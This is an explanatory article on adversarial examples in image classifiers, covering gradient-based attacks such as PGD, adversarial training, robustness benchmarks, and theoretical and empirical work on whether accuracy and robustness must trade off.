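# Adversarial robustness, interpretable features and human perception

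## Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. The most accurate classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled photographs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, to make such a network misclassify it. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep classifying correctly despite such changes. Researchers first studied it for reliability and security. They also began to connect it with perception when they found that networks trained to resist adversarial examples respond to images in ways that make more sense to people. These networks often lose some accuracy on ordinary images.

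A very small change to a picture can make a network misclassify it. *Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang, 2020) retraces a tutorial demonstration by Zico Kolter and Aleksander Mądry in which ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, correctly classifies a photograph of a pig. An attack then makes thirty small adjustments to the photograph, keeping each colour value within 2/255 of the original, which is two of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values in an ordinary image file. The network now classifies the picture as a wombat, although a person still sees the same pig.

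The limit of 2/255 is the attacker's perturbation budget, written ε. Researchers use a norm to measure the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms permit different attacks. Images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes on which much of this research relies, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values per image. Changing every value by 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 could use it all to turn one pixel from black to white, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

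Neither norm measures what people see. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is a large change in both norms, but hardly anyone would notice. Researchers use the norms because they are simple to compute with, and because a small enough budget in either one guarantees that the picture still shows the same thing.

### Finding the perturbation

Most attacks adapt the method used to train the network. The loss is a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. Training computes how the loss changes with the network's parameters and adjusts them to lower it. An attacker holds the parameters fixed, computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The input gradient is the direction of pixel changes that raises the loss fastest. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) write in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*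 that this gradient highlights the parts of the input that affect the loss most strongly, so it also gives a rough picture of what a network is sensitive to.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this adjustment many times. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

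Here $x^t$ is the current image, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $L$ the loss. The attack computes the input gradient $\nabla_x L$, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel value up or down by a fixed amount α. Some values may now lie outside the budget. The projection Π moves those back to the nearest permitted value, and the next step starts from there with a fresh gradient. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues began at a random point within a budget of 8/255 and took seven steps of 2/255. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.)

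This procedure is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks as a function of the pixels. To study these peaks, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images. The runs ended far apart from one another but at very similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that their search could have missed an isolated, much higher peak.

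### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on unmodified examples. Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximum selects the perturbation δ, from the set $S$ of changes that the budget allows, that gives this network the highest loss on this image. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst-case loss over images and labels from the data distribution $D$, and the outer minimum selects the parameters θ that make the average as small as possible. The label $y$ stays fixed, which assumes that no change in $S$ alters what the image shows. If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, by definition no permitted perturbation makes the network misclassify it.

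In practice, training alternates between the two problems. PGD attacks the current network on a batch of images, training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images, and PGD then attacks the updated network. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, justifies the parameter step for smooth functions if the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss still fell steadily.

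With seven attack steps, the procedure takes about eight gradient computations per parameter update, where ordinary training takes one. It also needs a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up giving every image the same label, even though the same networks could learn the task well from unmodified images. The attack used in training must also be strong. Networks trained against large one-step perturbations learned to handle those perturbations but had no resistance to PGD.

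A standard model is trained only to be accurate on unmodified data. A robust model keeps much of its accuracy under attack within a stated budget, nearly always because of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' wide network correctly classified 95.2% of unmodified CIFAR-10 test images after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Researchers have since studied whether this drop is avoidable.

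### Measuring robustness

Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, because the attacker may leave an image unchanged, but it can fall to zero. A standard CIFAR-10 network used in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) has a standard accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

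Researchers cannot check every perturbation within a budget, so they run attacks and count the images the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, which a better attack can only lower. The same robust network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Choosing a weak attack can therefore make a defence look more robust than it is, even unintentionally. Tsipras and colleagues note that later work showed many of the proposed robust training methods to be ineffective.

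AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, removes much of this freedom. It is a fixed ensemble of strong attacks. An attack succeeds if it causes any wrong answer, and an image counts as robustly classified only if every attack fails. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack at stated budgets, most commonly an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where some entries now exceed 70%. Salvatore and colleagues point out that even these scores are upper bounds, because stronger attacks may yet be found. The leaderboard still provides a common measure of robustness, which later comparisons of robust models with people and with brains depend on.

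### Explanations before 2018

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that would make a network assign an image to a label of their choosing. For AlexNet, then a leading network for photographs, they showed altered pictures of various objects, all of which the network labelled "ostrich". The typical change per pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps. Random noise was far less effective. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of the classifications correct, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth of that size left none correct.

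Szegedy and colleagues also found that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, a property called transferability. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They then took test images altered to fool a network trained on the first half and enlarged the alterations to a standard deviation of 0.1. These images fooled a differently shaped network trained on the same half 98% of the time and a network trained on the other half 43% of the time. Random noise of the same size caused error rates under 3%. At their original, minimal size, the alterations transferred much less often (26.2% and 5.9%, respectively). Still, the transfer between halves indicates that adversarial examples do not arise solely from quirks of one training run or one sample of data.

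Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets in the space of possible images. These pockets would be so improbable that a test set almost never contains an adversarial example, yet so dense, like the rational numbers among the reals, that one lies close to every image. This would explain how a network can have high test accuracy and still be vulnerable on every image. It explains little about why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since there is no reason two networks should have their pockets in the same places.

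Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Consider a linear model that multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and sums the results. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, this raises the model's output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even though ε stays fixed. With ε = 0.007 and $m$ = 0.01 (a figure invented for illustration), the output moves by 0.007 when there are 100 pixel values and by more than 10 when there are 150,528, the number in a typical input to an ImageNet classifier. Random noise has no such effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

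Modern networks consist largely of linear pieces because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore reasoned that an attack designed for a linear model should work on them too. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε along the signs of the input gradient. On MNIST, a step of ε = 0.25 left the digits easy to read but raised one network's error rate to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. The linear account also better explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If a whole direction in pixel space is harmful, networks that learn similar weights from the same task will share harmful directions. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. When the deep network and a much less linear model both erred, they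 agreed only 54.3% of the time.

Later evidence counts against the strict form of this account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced exactly where a network switches from one linear piece to another. It found that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie on different pieces, and that the network switches more often along the attack direction than along a random one. Salvatore and colleagues add that if networks were linear near each image, a one-step attack would work as well as PGD, which takes many steps, but PGD is clearly stronger. Neither point refutes the looser claim that many small changes add up, since a loss can climb steadily across many pieces, but linearity alone looks insufficient to explain adversarial examples.

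Other explanations were geometric. In 2016 Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin based theirs on the image manifold, the small, structured part of pixel space that contains natural images. Images hardly vary in some directions, so training data barely constrain the classifier there, and its decision boundary can tilt until it passes very close to the images. In 2018 papers by Justin Gilmer, Ali Shafahi and their colleagues attributed adversarial examples to high dimensionality itself. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point lies close to any region that is not vanishingly small, so a classifier that errs on even a small share of inputs may have an error near almost all of them. The same year, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues pointed to a shortage of data. In a simple Gaussian model with $d$ dimensions, the number of examples needed for robust classification grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{d}$,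 far beyond what ordinary accuracy requires.

Salvatore and colleagues report that the field has still not reached a consensus. Most early accounts treated adversarial examples as some kind of defect. Szegedy and colleagues wrote of "blind spots", and Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a "Potemkin village", a convincing front with nothing behind it. A network turns an image into a long list of activations, its representation, usually read from the layer just before the output. Goodfellow and colleagues' criticism was of using distances between representations to estimate how similar two images look to a person, which is hard to defend if two images that look identical can land in different classes. Yet their paper also contains an early hint in the other direction, since the network's weights became noticeably more localized and easier to interpret after adversarial training.

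Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor a pig's snout over any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. If photographs contain predictive patterns that people cannot see, a network that relies on them has learned something true about its data, but an attacker can still fool it by altering those patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) observe in *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features* that people who regard adversarial examples as aberrations naturally treat robustness as a goal separate from accuracy, to be pursued through better regularization or by cleaning up the inputs. This approach assumes that the network has learned something false. Later work investigates whether adversarial examples result from a flaw in the model or from predictive patterns in the data.

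## A simple problem in which high accuracy rules out robustness

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a small classification problem in which predictive patterns in the data make every highly accurate classifier vulnerable. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of $d+1$ numbers:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

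The first number is a strong feature, which equals the label with probability $p \ge 1/2$. The other $d$ numbers are weak features. Each follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η when the label is +1 and −η when the label is −1. Because η is small, these two distributions overlap almost completely, so a single weak feature is barely useful for predicting the label. Given the label, all the features are independent.

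### A worked example

With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of any one of them matches the label 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 is much less noisy. It has a mean of 0.03$y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction. A classifier that outputs this sign has a standard accuracy of about 99.9%, compared with 95% for one that outputs the strong feature when $p$ = 0.95.

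An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.06, which is 2η, can subtract 0.06$y$ from every weak feature. Each change is small compared with the feature's natural spread of 1, but together the changes move the mean of the average from 0.03$y$ to −0.03$y$. That mean is three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so the first classifier's accuracy drops to about 0.1%. With the same budget, the attacker can move the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign, so the second classifier still scores 95%.

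Goodfellow and colleagues had already described how small changes add up in a linear model. In this problem the weak features also help predict the label, so training for accuracy favors a classifier that uses them. Tsipras and colleagues call the strong feature robust and the weak features non-robust.

### Why no classifier escapes

A cleverer classifier might seem able to combine the two kinds of feature and keep the advantages of both. Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues rules this out. If a classifier of any kind has a standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ budget of 2η or more is at most

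$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The proof uses two error rates. Let $a$ be the classifier's error rate on inputs whose strong feature agrees with the label, and $b$ its error rate on inputs whose strong feature disagrees. The first group makes up a share $p$ of inputs and the second $1-p$, so the standard error is $pa + (1-p)b$, which is at most δ by assumption.

The attacker subtracts 2η$y$ from each weak feature and leaves the strong feature alone. Consider an input with label +1 whose strong feature is also +1. After the attack, its weak features follow exactly the distribution of class −1, while its strong feature is still +1. Statistically, it is identical to an unmodified input of class −1 whose strong feature disagrees with the label. The classifier correctly answers −1 on most of those inputs, and −1 is the wrong answer here. It gives the right answer, +1, only as often as it errs on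 those inputs. The same swap happens in the other three cases, and because the two labels are equally common, the rates average out as follows:

| Strong feature | Share of inputs | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under this attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the label | $p$ | $1-a$ | $b$ |
| Disagrees with the label | $1-p$ | $1-b$ | $a$ |

Robust accuracy is therefore at most $pb + (1-p)a$. Multiplying the standard error by $p/(1-p)$ gives $pb + \frac{p^2}{1-p}a$. This is at least as large as the bound, because $p^2 \ge (1-p)^2$ when $p$ is at least one half. So robust accuracy is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the standard error.

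With $p$ = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% the bound is also 95%, which the strong feature achieves by itself. The proof shows that to reach the 19% bound, a classifier with a 1% error rate would have to make all its errors on the 5% of inputs whose strong feature disagrees with the label. It would be wrong on a fifth of those inputs, and under attack it would be right on a fifth of the other 95%, which is 19% of all inputs.

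This attack uses the label but no knowledge of the classifier. The same perturbed inputs therefore fool every accurate classifier for this problem, including classifiers trained on separate samples. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that a similar effect may explain why adversarial examples transfer between real networks.

### More data and adversarial training

Theorem 2.1 concerns the distribution itself, so a larger training set cannot remove the conflict. The bound applies even to the Bayes-optimal classifier, which outputs the more probable label given full knowledge of the distribution. In the worked example, this classifier adds up each feature's contribution to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities. The strong feature contributes about 2.9 toward one label or the other. The weak features together contribute an average of 18 toward the correct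 label, with a standard deviation of 6, so they nearly always determine the answer. The classifier is right on about 99.95% of unmodified inputs and on at most 0.6% under attack. In the Gaussian model of Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, by contrast, a classifier can be both robust and accurate, and the only obstacle is the number of examples needed to learn it.

Unlimited data also does not lead ordinary training to the 95% solution. Theorem 2.2 considers a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss penalizes inputs that fall on the wrong side of its boundary or too close to it. Tsipras and colleagues train it on the entire distribution and fix the length of its weight vector at 1. If η is at least $4/\sqrt{d}$ and $p$ is at most 0.975, minimizing the ordinary loss yields more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy against a budget of 2η. Minimizing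 the adversarial loss yields an accuracy of $p$, with or without an attack, for any budget below 1. (With 10,000 weak features the theorem requires η to be at least 0.04, slightly more than in the worked example.)

In the proof, the weak features all receive equal weight by symmetry, so they act as one combined feature. A classifier that gives this combined feature too little weight has an average loss of at least 0.016 on the inputs whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that ignores the strong feature has a total loss below 0.0004. The second classifier has the lower total loss whenever the strong feature is wrong at least 2.5% of the time, which explains the limit of 0.975. In adversarial training, each unit of weight on a weak feature adds η on average to the score for the correct label but lets the attacker subtract at least 2η, so the best weight is zero.

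Tsipras and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is necessary for meaningful robustness in this setting. Their proof covers linear classifiers with one particular loss, though they state that it adapts easily to others, such as logistic regression. The conclusion also depends on nobody removing the weak features beforehand. They tried something similar on a task with two handwritten digits. When they kept only the pixels most correlated with the label, ordinary training produced a more robust linear classifier than adversarial training had.

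### Whether the attacked inputs are adversarial examples

The attack in the proof makes inputs of one class look exactly like inputs of the other. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, object that such inputs are not adversarial examples. They count a misclassified input as adversarial only if its original label is still the most probable one under the data distribution. They illustrate this with two classes, one consisting of a single point at 0 and the other of a single point at ε. A classifier can separate them perfectly, but an attacker with budget ε can move either point onto the other. If the attacker moves the point at 0 to ε, it would be odd to count it as an error when the classifier assigns it to the class at ε.

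They apply the same test to a version of the toy problem with one weak feature, $p$ = 0.9 and η = 3. They take an input with label +1 whose strong feature is −1 and move its weak feature from 3 to −3. The label −1 is then about 600 million times as probable as +1. The strong feature of this input was already misleading, but the objection also holds for ordinary inputs. If the strong feature is +1, the odds still favor −1 by about 7 million to one. In the worked example with 10,000 weak features, more than 99% of attacked inputs more probably belong to the other class, which is why the Bayes-optimal classifier fails under attack.

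In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) generalize the objection. They count a perturbation only if a reference classifier gives the same answer before and after it. If the reference is Bayes-optimal and training may choose any classifier, minimizing standard and adversarial error together still yields a Bayes-optimal classifier, and the trade-off disappears. This follows almost directly from the definition, since no perturbation that counts can change the Bayes-optimal answer.

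Their analysis of the usual definition, which keeps the original label whatever the attacker does, is more informative. Under that definition, there is no trade-off if inputs almost never lie within ε of a point where the Bayes-optimal answer changes. In one example, the inputs fill two squares separated by a gap of width 2, and the more common label in each square is correct 70% of the time. Adversarial training keeps the standard error at 30%, the best possible, for attack budgets up to 1, half the gap's width. With larger budgets, the error can rise. The problem of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet this margin condition, because the average of the weak features typically lies 0.03 from zero and the attacker can move it by 0.06.

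Suggala and colleagues show that ordinary training can still fail to produce a robust classifier. If the data never vary in some directions, many classifiers are equally accurate and differ only in their weights along those directions. Gradient descent does not change these weights, so they keep their random starting values. In their Gaussian model, the resulting classifier is as accurate as possible, but a small attack fools it on at least 95% of inputs, even under the stricter definition. This vulnerability comes from features unrelated to the label, whereas the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues are predictive.

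The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, notes that a model's answer on a perturbed input can be compared with the original label, the model's own earlier answer, or the true label of the perturbed input. Theorem 2.1 uses the original label, while Stutz and colleagues use the true label after perturbation, so the theorem and the objection can both be true. Liu adds that the original label is more convenient because the true label of a perturbed input is usually unavailable. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on their definition, and about practice they say only that it is unclear whether real datasets have the suggested trade-off. On a synthetic dataset of letters, adversarial training matched the accuracy of ordinary training with roughly 1.5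 to 2 times as many examples.

### Whether people are a counterexample

Suggala and colleagues suggest that a person can serve as the reference classifier for images, because people often supply the labels. Their theorem then requires the person to be Bayes-optimal. If the person falls short of that, the most accurate classifier and the most robust one are again different. In the toy problem, the attack would never change the judgement of a person who can perceive only the strong feature. By this standard, the attacked inputs are adversarial examples, and the most accurate classifier is highly vulnerable to them. The objection therefore succeeds only if people use all the predictive information in a picture, including information in changes too small for them to see.

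Tsipras and colleagues recognize that their result seems to conflict with the common assumption that people are both accurate and robust classifiers, but they doubt that people disprove the trade-off. They reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features to which people are insensitive. They also argue that the trade-off could occur in practice even if a perfect classifier exists. If current networks owe part of their accuracy to non-robust features, adversarial training will stop them from using those features and so lower their accuracy, even if a better classifier could do without them. The first reply is tentative, since people can do worse than a network on a benchmark for other reasons. The second is harder to dismiss, but it leaves open the possibility that the trade-off comes from current models rather than from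 the task.

### Robust classifiers that must be more complex

Nakkiran (2019) develops that possibility in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*. He assumes that robust image classifiers exist, since people appear to be robust, and asks why training does not find them. He answers that they may have to be more complex than the classifiers we search among.

In Nakkiran's first construction, the label is +1 or −1, and every input consists of $n$ numbers, each equal to the label with probability 0.51 and to its opposite with probability 0.49. The attacker may change each number by up to 0.5. With 100,000 numbers, the sum averages 2,000 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 316, so its sign almost always matches the label. The attacker can shift the sum by 50,000, which is more than enough to reverse the sign. Random noise of the same size per number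 hardly affects the sum, much as real networks tolerate random noise better than adversarial perturbations. Nakkiran proves that no linear classifier is robust here, since a fixed share of inputs remains open to attack however large $n$ becomes. A slightly more complex classifier solves the problem by rounding each number to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding. Rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, so the attack has no effect.

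A trade-off still appears among the simple classifiers. For those that add up some subset of the numbers with equal weight, Nakkiran proves that

$$\text{adversarial error} + (\text{standard error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

for some positive constant γ. Using more numbers makes the classifier more accurate, but also gives the attacker more to manipulate. Someone who had tried only these classifiers might conclude that the task itself forced the choice.

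Rounding takes little computation, so Nakkiran adds a second construction in which robustness takes much more. Each input contains a string of random bits and one extra number. The label is a function of the bits that no algorithm can predict noticeably better than chance in less than exponential time. The extra number is ε if the label is 1 and 0 otherwise. A standard classifier can read the label from the extra number without error, but an attacker who can change each number by up to ε can remove that information. A robust classifier exists, but it has to compute the hard function. Nakkiran acknowledges that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, and proposes a more realistic version that uses a function that is hard only for neural networks of a given size. The observation by Mądry and colleagues that adversarial training needs large networks fits this account, although it does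 not show that larger networks would eliminate the loss of accuracy.

Nakkiran's constructions do not refute Theorem 2.1, because they use a different kind of data. If a number that should be +1 or −1 has become 0.5, a classifier can detect the change and correct it. In the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features vary continuously, so an attacked input looks like a normal member of the other class, and no classifier, however complex, can recover the original label. In the terms of Suggala and colleagues, Nakkiran's first construction satisfies the margin condition, while the problem of Tsipras and colleagues does not.

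Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, allow the classifier to be arbitrarily complex. They prove that the classifier with the lowest adversarial error has a boundary close to the Bayes-optimal one. The distance between the two is at most of order ε if the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth, and of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if it may have corners. They present this as a complement to earlier results about simple classifiers and count Theorem 2.1 among those results, although that theorem covers every classifier. Their own theorem assumes continuous probability densities, so it does not apply when a strong feature has only two possible values. It also bounds only a distance, and many inputs can lie between two boundaries that are close together. In the worked example, raising the threshold on the average of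 the weak features from 0 to 0.06 would misclassify 99.9% of the inputs with label +1.

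## Whether real images force a choice between accuracy and robustness

Theorem 2.1 proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but only for an invented distribution. Benchmark results show that current methods of training for robustness reduce accuracy on photographs. The methods themselves could be causing this loss, so the results do not establish that it is unavoidable.

### The cost of adversarial training

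Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large portions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with a few broad classes. When training examples were scarce, adversarial training raised standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. It acted as data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of images to teach it which changes to ignore. The benefit shrank with more examples, and on the full datasets robust networks were less accurate than standard ones. This gap widened as the allowed perturbations grew, and mixing unmodified images into the training batches did not prevent it.

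*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for one network design trained on CIFAR-10 against a one-step attack. As ε rose from 2/255 to 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255, standard accuracy fell from 89.0% to 85.7%, 79.8% and 71.1%. Robust accuracy, measured by AutoAttack at the ε used in training, fell from 76.1% at 2/255 to 32.1% at 12/255. A simpler one-step method had higher standard accuracy at 12/255, 80.2%, but its robust accuracy was zero, the same failure that Mądry and colleagues saw in one-step training.

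### How far apart the classes are

If two images with different labels lie within 2ε of each other, some third image lies within ε of both, and no classifier can be robust on the pair. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked how often this happens. For every image in four datasets they searched the training set for the nearest image with a different label, using ℓ∞ distance on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest distances they found were:

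| Dataset | Usual ε | Between two training images | Between a test and a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every measured distance between differently labelled images exceeds 2ε, twice the maximum perturbation. In CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ in at least one pixel value by 54 or more on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with contradictory labels, such as a photograph labelled once as a cat and once as a dog.

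Yang and colleagues call a distribution *r*-separated if differently labelled inputs are always at least 2*r* apart. They prove that such a distribution has a classifier that is always correct, even after any perturbation of size up to *r*. The classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class member. A picture of a horse is at least 2*r* from every other class, so a perturbation smaller than *r* leaves it less than *r* from the horses and more than *r* from everything else, and the classifier still labels it a horse. If the CIFAR-10 distances held for all possible images of its classes, *r* would be 0.106, or about 27/255, which is more than three times the usual perturbation limit.

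The proof depends on local smoothness. A function is locally Lipschitz with constant $L$ at radius *r* if moving an input by any distance up to *r* changes each output by at most $L$ times that distance. The class distances, divided by *r*, satisfy this with $L = 1/r$. Accuracy requires the right answer only at the images themselves. If the classes are far enough apart, a classifier can meet that requirement and still have scores that change slowly around each image, as robustness requires, by switching its answer in the empty space between classes.

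The two classes in Theorem 2.1 overlap, so there is no such space between them. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. Their measurements alone don't establish this, because any finite set of distinct images is separated by some distance, however the images are labeled. Their theorem requires a distance between the classes across all images that could occur. They acknowledge this, and argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since none appear in the test sets. They also note that these datasets are unusually clean and contain few dogs that look like cats.

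Building the classifier in the proof would also require every member of each class, including images that nobody has collected. To show that ordinary networks can represent a suitable classifier, Yang and colleagues trained a network with access to the test images. It reached 100.00% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 99.99% under attack. At least for a fixed set of images, this partly answers Nakkiran's worry that robust classifiers might be too complex for the networks in use. It does not show that training can find such a classifier without the test images.

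### What current methods learn instead

TRADES, a method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, makes the balance between the two goals adjustable. It minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{x'} L(f(x), f(x'))\right],$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's output on an image and $x'$ is any version of that image within the budget. The first term penalizes wrong answers on unmodified images. The second penalizes how far an attacker can move the output, whether or not the original answer was correct, and β sets its weight. Robust error divides in a similar way, into images that the network misclassifies anyway and images that it misclassifies only under attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, list a TRADES network for CIFAR-10 with 84.9% standard and 53.1% robust accuracy. Its robust error of 46.9% therefore consists of 15.1% ordinary mistakes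 and 31.8% that require an attack.

Yang and colleagues compared several training methods on CIFAR-10 and estimated each network's local Lipschitz constant by searching for the perturbation that changed the outputs most relative to its size. Robust accuracy here means accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack. Gradient regularization penalizes large input gradients during training.

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Estimated Lipschitz constant |
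|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Gradient regularization | 80.7% | 21.3% | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13 |

Robust networks are much smoother than the standard network, as the theorem would suggest. But smoothness does not fully explain their robustness, since gradient regularization produced a network almost as smooth as the adversarially trained one, but with half the robust accuracy.

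The effect of β varied with the dataset and the network. On Restricted ImageNet, raising it from 1 to 6 lowered standard accuracy from 92.3% to 88.9% and raised robust accuracy from 79.9% to 82.1%. On MNIST, the same increase lowered both accuracies for a small network. A larger network trained with β = 6 reached 98.7% robust accuracy and 99.6% standard accuracy, and the latter was slightly higher than the same network achieved with standard training. When the task is easy and the allowed perturbations are modest, a network can therefore become robust without losing standard accuracy.

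On CIFAR-10 the main problem is generalization, meaning how well performance on the training images carries over to new ones. The adversarially trained network in the table was both accurate and robust on its training images, classifying 99.8% of them correctly and about 93% under attack. On test images those figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to improve generalization. On SVHN, dropout raised the standard accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10 with β = 6, robust accuracy rose by nearly four points, but standard accuracy hardly changed and remained nine points below that of the standard network. These figures come from single training runs.

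### Too few examples

A shortage of data, which Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues pointed to, may be one reason for poor generalization. In their Gaussian model, an input is a long list of numbers, each equal to +1 or −1, depending on the class, plus noise. The learner doesn't know which sign goes with which class at each position. It can reverse the signs of the training examples from the second class, average all the examples, and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

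Suppose each input has 10,000 numbers and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 5 (figures chosen for illustration). With a single training example, the weights consist mostly of noise, but the errors this causes on new inputs largely cancel, and standard accuracy is above 99.9%. An attacker who can change every number by 0.5 can choose the direction of each change based on the sign of its weight, so the errors add up and robust accuracy is close to zero. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise in the weights enough to bring robust accuracy above 99%.

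This explains low robust accuracy better than it explains why standard accuracy falls. In 2020 Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues described how a shortage of data could also lower standard accuracy. When examples are scarce, many functions fit them, and training typically produces a simple one. Requiring the function to give the same output on perturbed copies of the examples can change which function is the simplest that fits, and the new one may do worse on ordinary inputs.

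A small regression problem shows how. Each input has three numbers, and the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$, so $x_3$ is irrelevant. In every training example, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are zero. The smallest weights that fit the data are (1, 0, 0). Now add copies of the examples shifted by multiples of (−1, 1, 3), which doesn't change the correct output. The smallest weights that fit everything become (1, 0.1, 0.3). The learner is now unaffected by the shift, but it gives weight to the irrelevant number. If $x_2$ has variance 1 in new inputs and $x_3$ has variance 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.71. The conflict here comes entirely from missing data, because with more varied training data the learner would find (1, 1, 0), which is correct on all inputs and unaffected by the shift.

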